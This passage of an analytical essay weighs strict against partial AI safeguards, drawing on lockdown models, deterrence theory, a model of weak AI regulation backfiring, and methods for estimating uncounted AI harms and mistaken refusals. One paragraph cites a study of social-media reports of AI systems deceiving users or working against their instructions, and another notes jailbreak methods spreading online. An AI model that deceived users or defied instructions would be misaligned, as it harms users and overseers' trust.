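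Caulkins and colleagues found four broad strategies, ranging from brief lockdowns that only lowered the peak of infections to sustained ones that kept infections within hospital capacity. For some parameter values, two or even three of the strategies did equally well from the same starting point. Small changes in the relative weight of health and economic harm could change which one was best. They conclude that people can agree about the disease and the economics and still favour very different policies. Sometimes the best strategy involved two lockdowns, so a second lockdown did not necessarily mean that the first had failed.

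In this model, the best unemployment rate at some moments could be low, medium or high, but nothing in between. Moderate policies are therefore not always bad. A medium lockdown could be as good as a severe one, even though a level between the two would be worse than both. Two politicians who split the difference between their proposals could easily end up at one of the bad levels.

*Optimal COVID-19 Quarantine and Testing Policies* (Piguillem and Shi, 2020) fits a model to the outbreak in Italy. It uses deaths above the normal level rather than reported cases, which greatly understated the epidemic. It distinguishes suppression, which aims to eliminate the virus, from mitigation, which aims only to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

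The choice between suppression and mitigation depended largely on whether the virus could be eliminated. Standard models allow fractions of a person to be infected, so the number of infections never reaches zero and grows again when restrictions end. Piguillem and Shi instead assumed, in some versions of their model, that the virus disappears when fewer than one person carries it. Suppression could then be the best policy. It could also be best if people expected a vaccine in one to two years. A vaccine expected much later had little effect on current policy, and one expected immediately made a lockdown unnecessary. If neither elimination nor a vaccine was possible, mitigation was always better than suppression.

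When the value placed on human life was below a certain level, the best policy was not to intervene. Above that level, the best policy jumped to a lockdown, either mitigation or suppression, and raising the value further barely changed how strict each was or how long it lasted. Piguillem and Shi point out that social welfare had two peaks, one for each kind of lockdown. An analyst who tightens a policy as long as the next step brings a net benefit, as in the simple model of the previous section, may stop at the lower peak.

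Piguillem and Shi also compared the best policies with what Italy did. In an early version of their model, which they summarised in a 2020 column, the best mitigation policy shut down 10% to 15% of economic activity for about 65 days, and the best suppression policy shut down 60% for 75 days. Italy's lockdown was too harsh for the first and too soft for the second. Whether this makes it a halfway policy depends on what else the government could do, because when the model allowed mass testing, the lockdown closely resembled the best suppression policy. They also hesitated to call the lockdown a mistake, given what was known at the time.

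Testing changes the result because a government that can identify carriers does not have to confine everyone. In the revised model, suppression shut down 60% of activity for 80 days without testing, but only 17% for three weeks with it. Better information reduced the burden on healthy people, much as a more accurate filter reduces over-refusal.

But in Piguillem and Shi's preferred mitigation scenario, Italy would have needed 12 million tests a day for the first month, and it barely reached 1 million. They also note that Alvarez and colleagues, using a similar model, found random testing not worth doing, so the benefit depends on the assumptions.

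### Should a policy follow the number of cases?

Governments often tighten restrictions when infections rise and relax them when infections fall. Pugliese Carratelli, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* that a single well-chosen level of intervention often does better. This holds when the harm from the disease and the cost of the intervention both grow in proportion to the number of infected people, as they do when a government isolates or treats patients. If there are ten times as many patients, isolating them costs ten times as much and does ten times as much good, so the best level of isolation stays the same.

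In simulations by Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues, policies that waited for infections to pass a threshold could lead to several times the total losses of the best constant policy, because infections grew exponentially in the meantime. The difference was small if the threshold was very low. They proved that tightening as infections rise is never best in the simplest of their three epidemic models, and extensive computation gave the same result for the other two. The best level of control could still change once much of the population had become immune.

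The result no longer holds for measures that burden everyone, such as stay-at-home orders. Closing every business makes little sense if it prevents ten infections, but might if it prevents a hundred thousand. The best policy can therefore become stricter as infections rise.

A policy that follows reported cases also responds to changes in the share of cases that are reported. If victims stop coming forward, reported cases fall and the policy relaxes, even though the harm has not changed. Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues say that where a constant policy is best, a policy that follows infections does even worse if the government has to infer how many there are. A constant policy avoids this problem, but choosing its level still requires data on how fast the harm spreads and how much the intervention slows it. An occasional careful study might supply these data, and is easier than keeping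 an accurate weekly count.

The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. Investigating accounts that have misused a model is like isolating patients, since much of the burden depends on how many such accounts there are. A filter that screens every request is more like a stay-at-home order, because it blocks some legitimate requests however rare misuse is. Its best setting therefore depends on how common misuse is, and developers still need to find that out even if they keep the setting constant.

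### Why a little more enforcement can achieve nothing

Rule-breaking can lead to more rule-breaking even if nobody teaches it to anyone else. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) gives the example of a teacher who can easily deal with one child throwing spitballs. If several children misbehave at once, she can't deal with them all, and they learn that they can get away with it. The same class with the same teacher could settle into either good or bad behaviour, depending on what happens early in the year.

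Kleiman illustrates this with two people, Al and Bob, who must each pay $10 to comply with a rule. The penalty for violating it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If only one violates the rule, he certainly pays $15. If both do, each has a 50% chance of punishment, for an expected cost of $7.50. Al moves first and knows that if he violates the rule, Bob will too, so both violate it.

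Suppose that 100 people all violate the rule at first, and that each decides what to do next assuming the others will keep violating it. The next table shows what happens as the authorities become able to punish more people.

| Punishments available | Expected penalty per violator | Resulting violations | Resulting punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3.00 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | $6.00 | 100 | 40 |
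| 60 | $9.00 | 100 | 60 |
| 70 | $10.50 | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the capacity from 20 to 60 triples the number of punishments and prevents no violations. Raising it to 70 ends both the violations and the punishments. The authorities can then return to a capacity of 20, because anyone who breaks the rule alone is certain to pay $15. Compliance would break down only if more than 30 people violated the rule at once, since the expected penalty would then fall below $10. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, call this use of a temporary increase tipping a situation from its high-violation equilibrium to its low-violation one.

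The authorities may not need the extra capacity. If they announce that they will punish Al first whenever both men violate the rule, Al faces a certain penalty and complies. Bob would then be certain to be punished if he violated the rule, so he complies too. With 100 people, the authorities can publish the order in which they will punish violators. Nobody wants to be the first violator on the list, so in theory nobody violates the rule. More realistically, the authorities could concentrate on a small group until its members comply, then extend the group. Kleiman and Kilmer found that this takes less punishment than random enforcement to move the system to high compliance, especially if warnings come first.

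This works only if people respond to the threat. If Al violates the rule anyway, he uses up the one available punishment every round, and Bob can violate it without being punished. Kleiman cites two real programmes as evidence that the idea is feasible. HOPE enforced the conditions of probation, and a drug crackdown in High Point relied on few arrests. But success with people on probation, whom the authorities already know by name, may not carry over to anonymous offenders.

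Punishment can also have side effects that this model leaves out. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* treats crime as contagious, with a threshold between low and high crime that resembles R₀. In its models, imprisoning more people can reduce or increase the spread of crime, depending on social conditions.

### How weak AI rules can reduce safety

A halfway policy can also backfire because a company that the rules do not cover does less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could happen when one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Their game has four steps:

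1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and makes it safe up to some level g.
4. The specialist adapts the model and raises its safety to a final level s.

Either company can drop out, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue rises with safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Let g be the safety the developer adds and s the final level after the specialist adds more. If the companies share revenue equally and the other parameters are set to 1, the developer's profit is s/2 − g² and the specialist's is s/2 − (s − g)². With no rules, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

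Now suppose the regulator requires a final level of 0.49 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. The developer can choose to add no safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. This lowers the developer's revenue by only 0.005 and its costs by 0.0625. The specialist's profit falls almost to zero, but it stays in business. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule.

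With an equal split, the formulas give the following results for other minimum levels:

| Minimum for the specialist alone | Safety added by the developer | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A safety minimum below about 0.375 has no effect. One between about 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, by as much as a quarter. A higher minimum makes it safer, but above 2 the product would be unprofitable and nobody would build it. In the paper's own example, the companies bargain over the split, and a minimum of 0.49 also lowers safety, from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will make the product less safe.

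Rules for both companies can avoid this. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, final safety doubles to 1.0 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would like this outcome without regulation, but they can't rely on each other to deliver it. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1.0. The developer's profit would then be only 0.125, so it would invest less in the first place. Regulation makes both safety levels binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

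They also give an example with three specialists in different fields. A minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer removed this effect and still improved the least safe product.

The paper does not test this theoretical result on real companies. The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rules. Customers may pay little for safety that protects other people. The developer would then invest less in safety even without a rule, so a weak rule would have less investment to undermine. Poor measurement makes the problem harder to avoid. A rule is weak if it demands less than companies would do anyway, so a regulator who doesn't know how safe products would be without the rule can't tell whether a given minimum is weak.

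### Do AI harms spread in the same way?

Some AI harms plausibly spread from person to person. Someone who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can post it online, where others can copy and adapt it. If the developer blocks only the exact wording, variants may replace it within days, so a partial fix may do little more than delay the harm. But the developer has an advantage over a health authority fighting an epidemic, because it can update a hosted model for all users at once. Blocking a method that 10,000 people know may take no more work than blocking one that ten people know. Acting early still prevents some harm, but it may never be too late to act.

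Released model weights are different because nobody can reliably recall public copies, and the copies don't die out as infections do. The best policy therefore depends on the starting point, as in the drug models. It is to guard the weights closely while they are secret and to limit the damage once they are public. Removing copies from a few websites could deter casual users, but it would do little to stop anyone determined to find one.

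Teams that review misuse could face the problem in Kleiman's model. If they can examine only a small fraction of suspicious accounts, hiring more reviewers might lead to more bans without reducing misuse. The same staff might reduce misuse more by concentrating on one kind until it became rare. However, the threat of a ban only deters people if a ban costs them more than they gain from the misuse. Someone who can open a new account for $2 will not give up misuse worth $10, even if a ban is certain. Checking users' identities could make bans harder to evade, but it would also burden legitimate users.

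The elimination dividend is usually missing. A developer can sometimes fix a product flaw permanently, but a filter against help with biological weapons has to keep running as long as the model is available and someone might want such help. If the filter costs as much to run when misuse is absent as when it is common, eliminating misuse brings no later saving. Strict prevention may still be the right choice for such a harm, but the damage it prevents each year has to justify that year's cost. Where a harm has neither a threshold nor a dividend, and nobody responds to a rule by doing less, a halfway policy may well be the best one.

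## How much AI harm goes uncounted?

The choice between the two policies in the worked example depended on whether more than a fifth of the harm was reported. The reported figures can't show this, but analysts can work out where cases get lost and sometimes estimate how many are missing.

### How a case gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a harm has to pass through before it appears in a public database. For example, if a fraudster uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money, the victim has to notice the fraud (detection) and realise that the voice was artificial (attribution). Some record has to survive, such as a saved voicemail (recording), and it has to reach someone who reports it, such as a journalist (disclosure). The database has to pick up the report (capture),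 and the case has to fit its definition of an AI incident (scope).

Mengesha and colleagues give no numbers for these stages, so the following figures are invented. They start with 1,000 frauds a year, and each share applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 50% | 250 |
| Recording | 80% | 200 |
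| Disclosure | 50% | 100 |
| Capture | 50% | 50 |
| Scope | 100% | 50 |

Multiplying the shares of cases that pass each stage gives a reporting share of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 5%. No stage loses more than half of the cases that reach it, yet 19 out of 20 never get into the database. In the two-policy example, a reported harm of 20 would correspond to a true harm of 400, and strict prevention would be the much better policy. If attribution and disclosure were complete, the reporting share would be 20%, and the same reported figure would correspond to a true harm of 100, the break-even point.

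Small errors in the shares multiply too. If each of the five shares below 100% were actually a quarter higher, the product would be about 15%. If each were a fifth lower, it would be about 1.6%. The true figure behind a reported 20 could then be anywhere from about 130 to 1,220. Strict prevention is cheaper across that whole range, but if the best estimate of the reporting share were close to 20%, errors of this size could easily reverse the choice.

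The 5% is also a share of cases rather than of harm. People who lose their savings are probably more likely to go to the police than people who lose $50, so the cases in the database probably account for more than 5% of the harm.

Much information about accidents can go missing even in aviation, an industry with long experience of investigating them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of accident records from several countries, cites a paper submitted to the UN's aviation agency on 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023. Only 57% had a published final report. The industry already knew about these accidents, so the information was lost at a single late stage. Less serious events can go unrecorded earlier. Pilots in Greece told interviewers that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discouraged them from reporting incidents.

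### Which harms drop out?

Some cases are more likely than others to be lost at these stages. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to record a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in America, or a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Lawsuits over biased algorithms are less certain to be recorded. Databases will probably miss the harm in their example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Nobody affected can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

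Slow harms are hard to report because they often have no specific date. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, can develop over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes it as one of the undercounted harms.

Other harms go uncounted because they are never made public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for posts on the social network X that suggest AI systems have deceived their users or worked against their instructions. Many users who encounter such behaviour may not report it, and some may not recognise it. Confidentiality rules often prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. The study concludes that its data almost certainly understate the true rate, but that nobody can tell by how much without the AI developers' internal monitoring data.

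Deliberate misuse is even harder to count, because attackers hide what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful relative to people's exposure to them, but found the evidence too weak to classify either trend. Developers consider strict prevention most often for misuse, so the evidence is poor where the choice of policy matters a great deal.

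A regulator who ranked harms by the number of database entries would therefore tend to be too strict about dramatic harms compared with slow or hidden ones. Dividing every count by the same estimate of the share of harms that get reported would not fix this, because that share varies by type of harm.

### Comparing two lists

Researchers can estimate the missing cases with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To count fish, for example, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. Two lists of incidents can serve as the two catches.

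Suppose that one database contains 200 incidents and another contains 150, with 60 in common. The second database has 60 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it has also caught 30% of all incidents, its 150 entries are 30% of the total, so the total is 500. The general formula is

total = (entries in list A × entries in list B) ÷ entries in both.

The two databases name 290 different incidents between them, so about 210 are missing from both.

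The calculation assumes that an incident's presence on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. Two databases that follow the same news violate this assumption. Suppose there are 1,500 incidents, of which 500 made the news, and each database picks its entries independently from those 500. They could easily end up with 200 and 150 entries, with 60 in common. The formula would again give 500, which is the number of incidents in the news and omits the other 1,000.

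This is a serious problem for AI incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically, held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially.

Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If analysts recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the formula would give 750 instead of 500. Such errors are likely because the OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may treat a later article about the same event as a new incident. An estimate from these two databases could therefore be too low or too high.

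The method is more useful when the lists come from different kinds of sources. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to several lists of military personnel who developed ALS, a fatal nerve disease, after the 1991 Gulf War. Including missed cases raised the estimated yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those sent to the war, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among those who were not. The lists had therefore caught about 75% of the estimated cases in the first group and 86% in the second. After the correction, the rate among those sent to the war was 73% higher than among the others, up from 50% higher. Uneven reporting had hidden part of the difference, even though the lists were far more complete than any list of AI harms is likely to be.

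Analysts can also use this method to estimate the severity of uncounted harm. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) compares which reporting systems recorded each fatal incident to estimate how many incidents they all missed and how many people died in them. An AI version would need at least one list of incidents that doesn't depend on journalists. Insurance claims or hospital admissions would probably add more than another database of news reports, although the people compiling them would still have to notice that AI was involved.

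### Putting bounds on the missing harm

Analysts who don't trust the assumptions behind capture–recapture can instead calculate lower and upper limits on the harm. Suppose that 50 reported cases did $20 million of damage in total, and that a single case can't do more than $1 million. If a survey shows that there were 100 cases altogether, the 50 unreported ones did between zero and $50 million of damage, so the true total is between $20 million and $70 million. Even $70 million is below the break-even harm of $100 million, so tolerance is cheaper however much damage the unreported cases did.

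If there were 1,000 cases, the range would be $20 million to $970 million, and either policy could be cheaper. Each unreported case widens the range by $1 million. In this example, the range shows which policy is cheaper only if fewer than 80 cases are unreported.

Collecting the same kind of reports for another ten years would not solve the problem, because they would still leave out the cases people don't report. This is called partial identification, which means the data can narrow the harm to a range but can't determine its exact value. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using such bounds with incident databases.

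Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the unreported cases are on average no worse than the reported ones, which cost $400,000 each, the upper limit for 1,000 cases falls from $970 million to $400 million. That assumption is reasonable for fraud if people mostly report large losses. It is less convincing for harms that victims are ashamed of, since they may be least willing to discuss the worst cases.

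The bounds also require a limit on the damage per case and a count of all cases. The damage from help with a biological attack has no obvious limit, so the range would have no useful upper end. Where no good data exist, Mengesha and colleagues ask experts for a plausible range, and don't give an estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100. The range from $20 million to $970 million would pass that test, but it doesn't show which policy is cheaper. Choosing a policy with that range requires a decision rule, which the next section discusses.

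### What chatbot providers can count

Companies that run chatbots can see how many people use them, so they can calculate rates as well as totals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes that the company made to ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI also published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, which the news report *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* lists:

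| Sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

These percentages are small, but they represent many people. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of about 850 million weekly users for December 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.3 million people a week and 0.07% is about 600,000. The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), only about 0.01% of messages contained signs of psychosis or mania.

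The estimates describe people in distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and talking to the chatbot may have helped some of them. Measuring the harm would require knowing how they would have fared without ChatGPT.

OpenAI also has to identify these users, and small errors matter more when a condition is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users. If it flags nobody wrongly but misses half of the people at risk, the true share is 0.30%. If it misses nobody but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, the true share is about 0.05%. The classifier would be right about more than 99.8% of users in both cases, but the estimates differ by a factor of six. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, failures to block content usually happened because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. The same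 kind of error in a count would make the problem look smaller than it is.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. They assumed that 0.15% of weekly users had a relevant conversation, and that users of other chatbots behaved like users of ChatGPT. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share of bad answers from the default model, which fell from about 60% in early 2024 to about 8% at the end of 2025. Combining these estimates gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

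On these figures, total harm grew by about two thirds while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in this. They ran simulations that allowed for errors in their estimates. Harm per conversation fell while exposure grew in 59% of the simulations, both rose in 10%, and they could not classify the trends in 32%.

The totals are probably too high, because the 60% and 8% come from conversations that OpenAI chose for being difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on its mental health tests are not representative of average traffic. If the model failed in 6% of ordinary conversations in 2024 rather than 60%, the estimate for that year would be 240,000. The fall in harm per conversation is less sensitive to this, but it is based on the same tests. The assumed number of at-risk users affects harm and exposure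 equally, so it cancels out of harm per conversation.

The estimate is hard to check against other providers. Google had not published comparable figures for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. Incident databases don't help much either. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. These cases were suicides or other acts of violence or self-harm, whereas the estimate of 4 million counts bad answers, most of which presumably did not lead to an injury. Dividing the number of cases by the estimate would therefore not give a meaningful share of harm that gets reported.

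### What incident databases can and cannot show

A database can show that a kind of harm happens and how it came about. It can usually also give a minimum number of cases, but that number needs careful interpretation. The AI Incident Database had two entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025 that matched the question about self-harm. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

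*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which records failures by AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, has similar limits. One independent research site supplied more of its records than any other source, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible than others. Each attack gets one record, however many victims it has, and successful safeguards seldom lead to a report. The registry therefore warns against using its counts to estimate how common failures are or which companies are riskiest.

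Companies that file with the SEC, the American financial regulator, must tell investors about important risks and can be liable for misleading statements, so their filings might help fill the gaps. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 and compared it with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies.

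Allmendinger and colleagues could compare company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk in either. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but its parent company, Alphabet, did not name this type of risk in its filings. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

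These figures aren't reporting shares in the sense used here, because all 1,901 incidents were already public and the study can't measure how many harms nobody reported. It also matches incidents to disclosures by type of risk, so a general warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" can count as disclosure. When Allmendinger and colleagues counted any mention of AI harm as disclosure, the share of incidents without disclosure fell from 50% to 26%. The study also excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

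The study shows why changes in disclosure are a poor guide to changes in harm. The share of incidents involving a risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies mostly added AI risks to their filings at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Only 6% of these additions followed an incident of the same type at the company in the previous year. A count of warnings in filings would have shown AI risk surging in early 2024 because that was the first annual reporting season after the release.

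### Are there fewer incidents per use?

The number of incidents may be rising simply because more people are using AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to construct a measure similar to road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and content reports and account bans from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combines counts of users and messages with computation and business spending.

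From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its original level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that Trout and colleagues calculated by leaving out one or two of their data sources. In the exception, which measured incidents only by the companies' own disclosures, the ratio rose sharply, partly because data for 2023 were missing.

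This makes it unlikely that one unusual source produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias that most of the sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting "heavily dominates" in the AI Incident Database, as journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. Leaving out that database makes the fall in the ratio about 69% instead of 80%. If the overall reporting share had dropped from 10% to 2%, that would explain the whole 80% fall, and a smaller drop would explain part of it.

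Measured usage also grows faster than the number of occasions on which something could go wrong, because newer models use far more computation to answer a question and Google runs AI on ordinary searches. Comparing OpenAI's moderation actions with ChatGPT messages avoids this problem. Between 2024 and 2025, the actions grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions to messages fell by only 12%.

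Even a reliable fall in the ratio would not be enough to choose a policy. Total recorded incidents still nearly quadrupled, and the index counts a blocked request and a wrongful-death lawsuit as the same kind of event. But if legitimate use grows 19-fold and harm only fourfold, a filter that blocks a fixed share of requests will block many more legitimate ones for each harm it prevents.

### What the law adds to the data

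Reporting laws could provide better figures, but so far they cover few harms. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the duties as follows:

| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
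| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar group of developers | Similar events |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so the reporting share may be higher for a European regulator than for a company or researcher who relies on public sources. In the EU, though, reports go to different bodies that have no duty to combine them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. The American laws will produce little information about common harms, and catastrophes are rare enough that several years without a report would reveal little about the risk.

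### When a policy changes the figures

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to study trends because a constant bias cancels out. If 5% of cases get reported every year and the number of reports doubles, harm has doubled too. But a new safety policy can change the share of cases that get reported as well as the harm, and then the trend in reports doesn't show whether the policy worked.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of AI harm a year, and 50 are reported. A new rule halves the harm to 500 cases, but it also requires companies to look for problems, which raises the share reported from 5% to 20%. Reports double to 100, so a successful rule appears to have made matters worse. Trout and colleagues describe this bias in AI companies' figures. A company that invests more in detecting violations finds more of them, even if each message has become less likely to cause harm.

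If the rule punishes companies for every incident they disclose, harm could stay at 1,000 cases while the share reported falls from 5% to 2%. Reports would drop from 50 to 20, and the rule would appear to have reduced harm. The Greek pilots' fear of blame also discourages reporting, on a smaller scale. To reduce this fear, Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's for aviation, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

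The number of reports can also change when the policy doesn't. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that voluntary reports increased after accidents in American commercial aviation. It also cites a finding that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. A regulator who introduced a strict rule just after a widely publicised AI failure could therefore see reports rise for reasons unrelated to the rule.

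### The uncounted cost of strictness

Mistaken refusals go uncounted in much the same way as harms. A user whose legitimate request is blocked will complain only if they realise the refusal was a mistake, think it worth reporting, and find someone to report it to. Many will try another chatbot or give up. Developers can count blocked requests in their own records and check a sample for mistakes, which makes over-refusal easier to measure than most harms. But the records contain nothing from people who have stopped asking. A fall in blocked requests could mean that a filter has improved or that the users it wrongly blocked have left.

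In the two-policy example, suppose the 60 for strict prevention is 20 in running costs plus 40 for blocked use, and the 40 counts only part of the true loss. Tolerance still costs 10, and the reported harm is still 20. The next table shows how small the share of harm that is reported has to be before strict prevention becomes cheaper.

| Share of the loss from blocked use that is counted | True cost of strict prevention | Strict prevention is cheaper if the reporting share for harm is below |
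|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 11% |
| 20% | 220 | 4.8% |

If only a fifth of the loss from blocked use is counted, strict prevention is no longer the better policy at the fraud example's 5% reporting share. With the full loss included, strict prevention totals 240, against 230 for tolerance. An analyst who corrects the harm figures for underreporting but estimates the loss from refusals using complaints would choose the wrong policy.

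## How should one choose when severity is known only within a range?

In the two-policy example, the policies cost the same when baseline harm (H) is 100. Reported harm is 20, so if between 5% and 50% of harm is reported, H is between 40 and 400, and either policy could be cheaper. Tolerance is cheaper by 30 if H is 40, and strict prevention is cheaper by 150 if H is 400.

### Why more data may not narrow the range

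More reports of the same kind would not narrow this range, which is the problem of partial identification described earlier. Dominitz and Manski (2025) show in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that surveys have the same problem when many people don't answer. In July 2025, the response rate of America's Current Population Survey was 67.1%. Suppose the survey had asked whether an AI system had cost the household money, and 10% of those who answered had said yes. The true share would be 6.7% if none of the households that didn't answer had lost money, and 39.6% if all of them had. The range is 33 percentage points wide because 33% of households didn't answer, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. Recent American election polls have had response rates below 2%, which would make the range more than 98 points wide.

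Analysts often avoid the problem by assuming that the missing answers resemble the ones they have, which here would give exactly 10%. Dominitz and Manski think this assumption is seldom credible in surveys. Weaker assumptions can still help. For example, assuming that between 5% and 20% of the households that didn't answer lost money puts the overall share between 8.4% and 13.3%. Conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a dilemma Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

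A different kind of data can also narrow the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the example of three clinicians whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 50% and 60%. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but it contributes nothing to the result. In the two-policy example, insurance claims might put H only roughly, between 120 and 900. Combined with the existing range of 40 to 400, they would still show that H is at least 120, so strict prevention is cheaper.

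A range can also be too wide. Dominitz and Manski use the word "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information and treats almost anything as possible. They consider this as much of a mistake as false certainty.

### Three rules for choosing

When the range includes the break-even point, the decision maker needs a rule. The oldest is to choose the policy with the lowest *expected cost*, which is the average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that H is 40 with a probability of 70% and 400 with a probability of 30%. The expected costs are:

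- strict prevention: 0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 80 = 67.4
- tolerance: 0.7 × 32 + 0.3 × 230 = 91.4

Strict prevention is the better choice because its expected loss is lower, even though tolerance will probably turn out to have had the smaller loss. If the lower severity has a probability of 90% and the higher 10%, tolerance is better, with an expected loss of 51.8 against 63.8 for strict prevention. The two policies tie when the higher severity has a probability of one in six.

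The other two rules don't use probabilities. Under *maximin*, the decision maker chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, they choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's *regret* is the difference between its total and the lowest total available for the same H. If H is 40, the total is 62 under strict prevention and 32 under tolerance, so the regret of strict prevention is 30.

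| Range of H | Worst total, strict prevention | Worst total, tolerance | Largest regret, strict prevention | Largest regret, tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 400 | 80 | 230 | 30 | 150 |
| 40 to 125 | 66.25 | 78.75 | 30 | 12.5 |

If severity H is between 40 and 400, maximin and minimax regret both favor strict prevention. If the range is 40 to 125, maximin still favors strict prevention, but minimax regret favors tolerance, because tolerance is at most 12.5 worse than strict prevention (when H is 125), while strict prevention can be 30 worse than tolerance (when H is 40).

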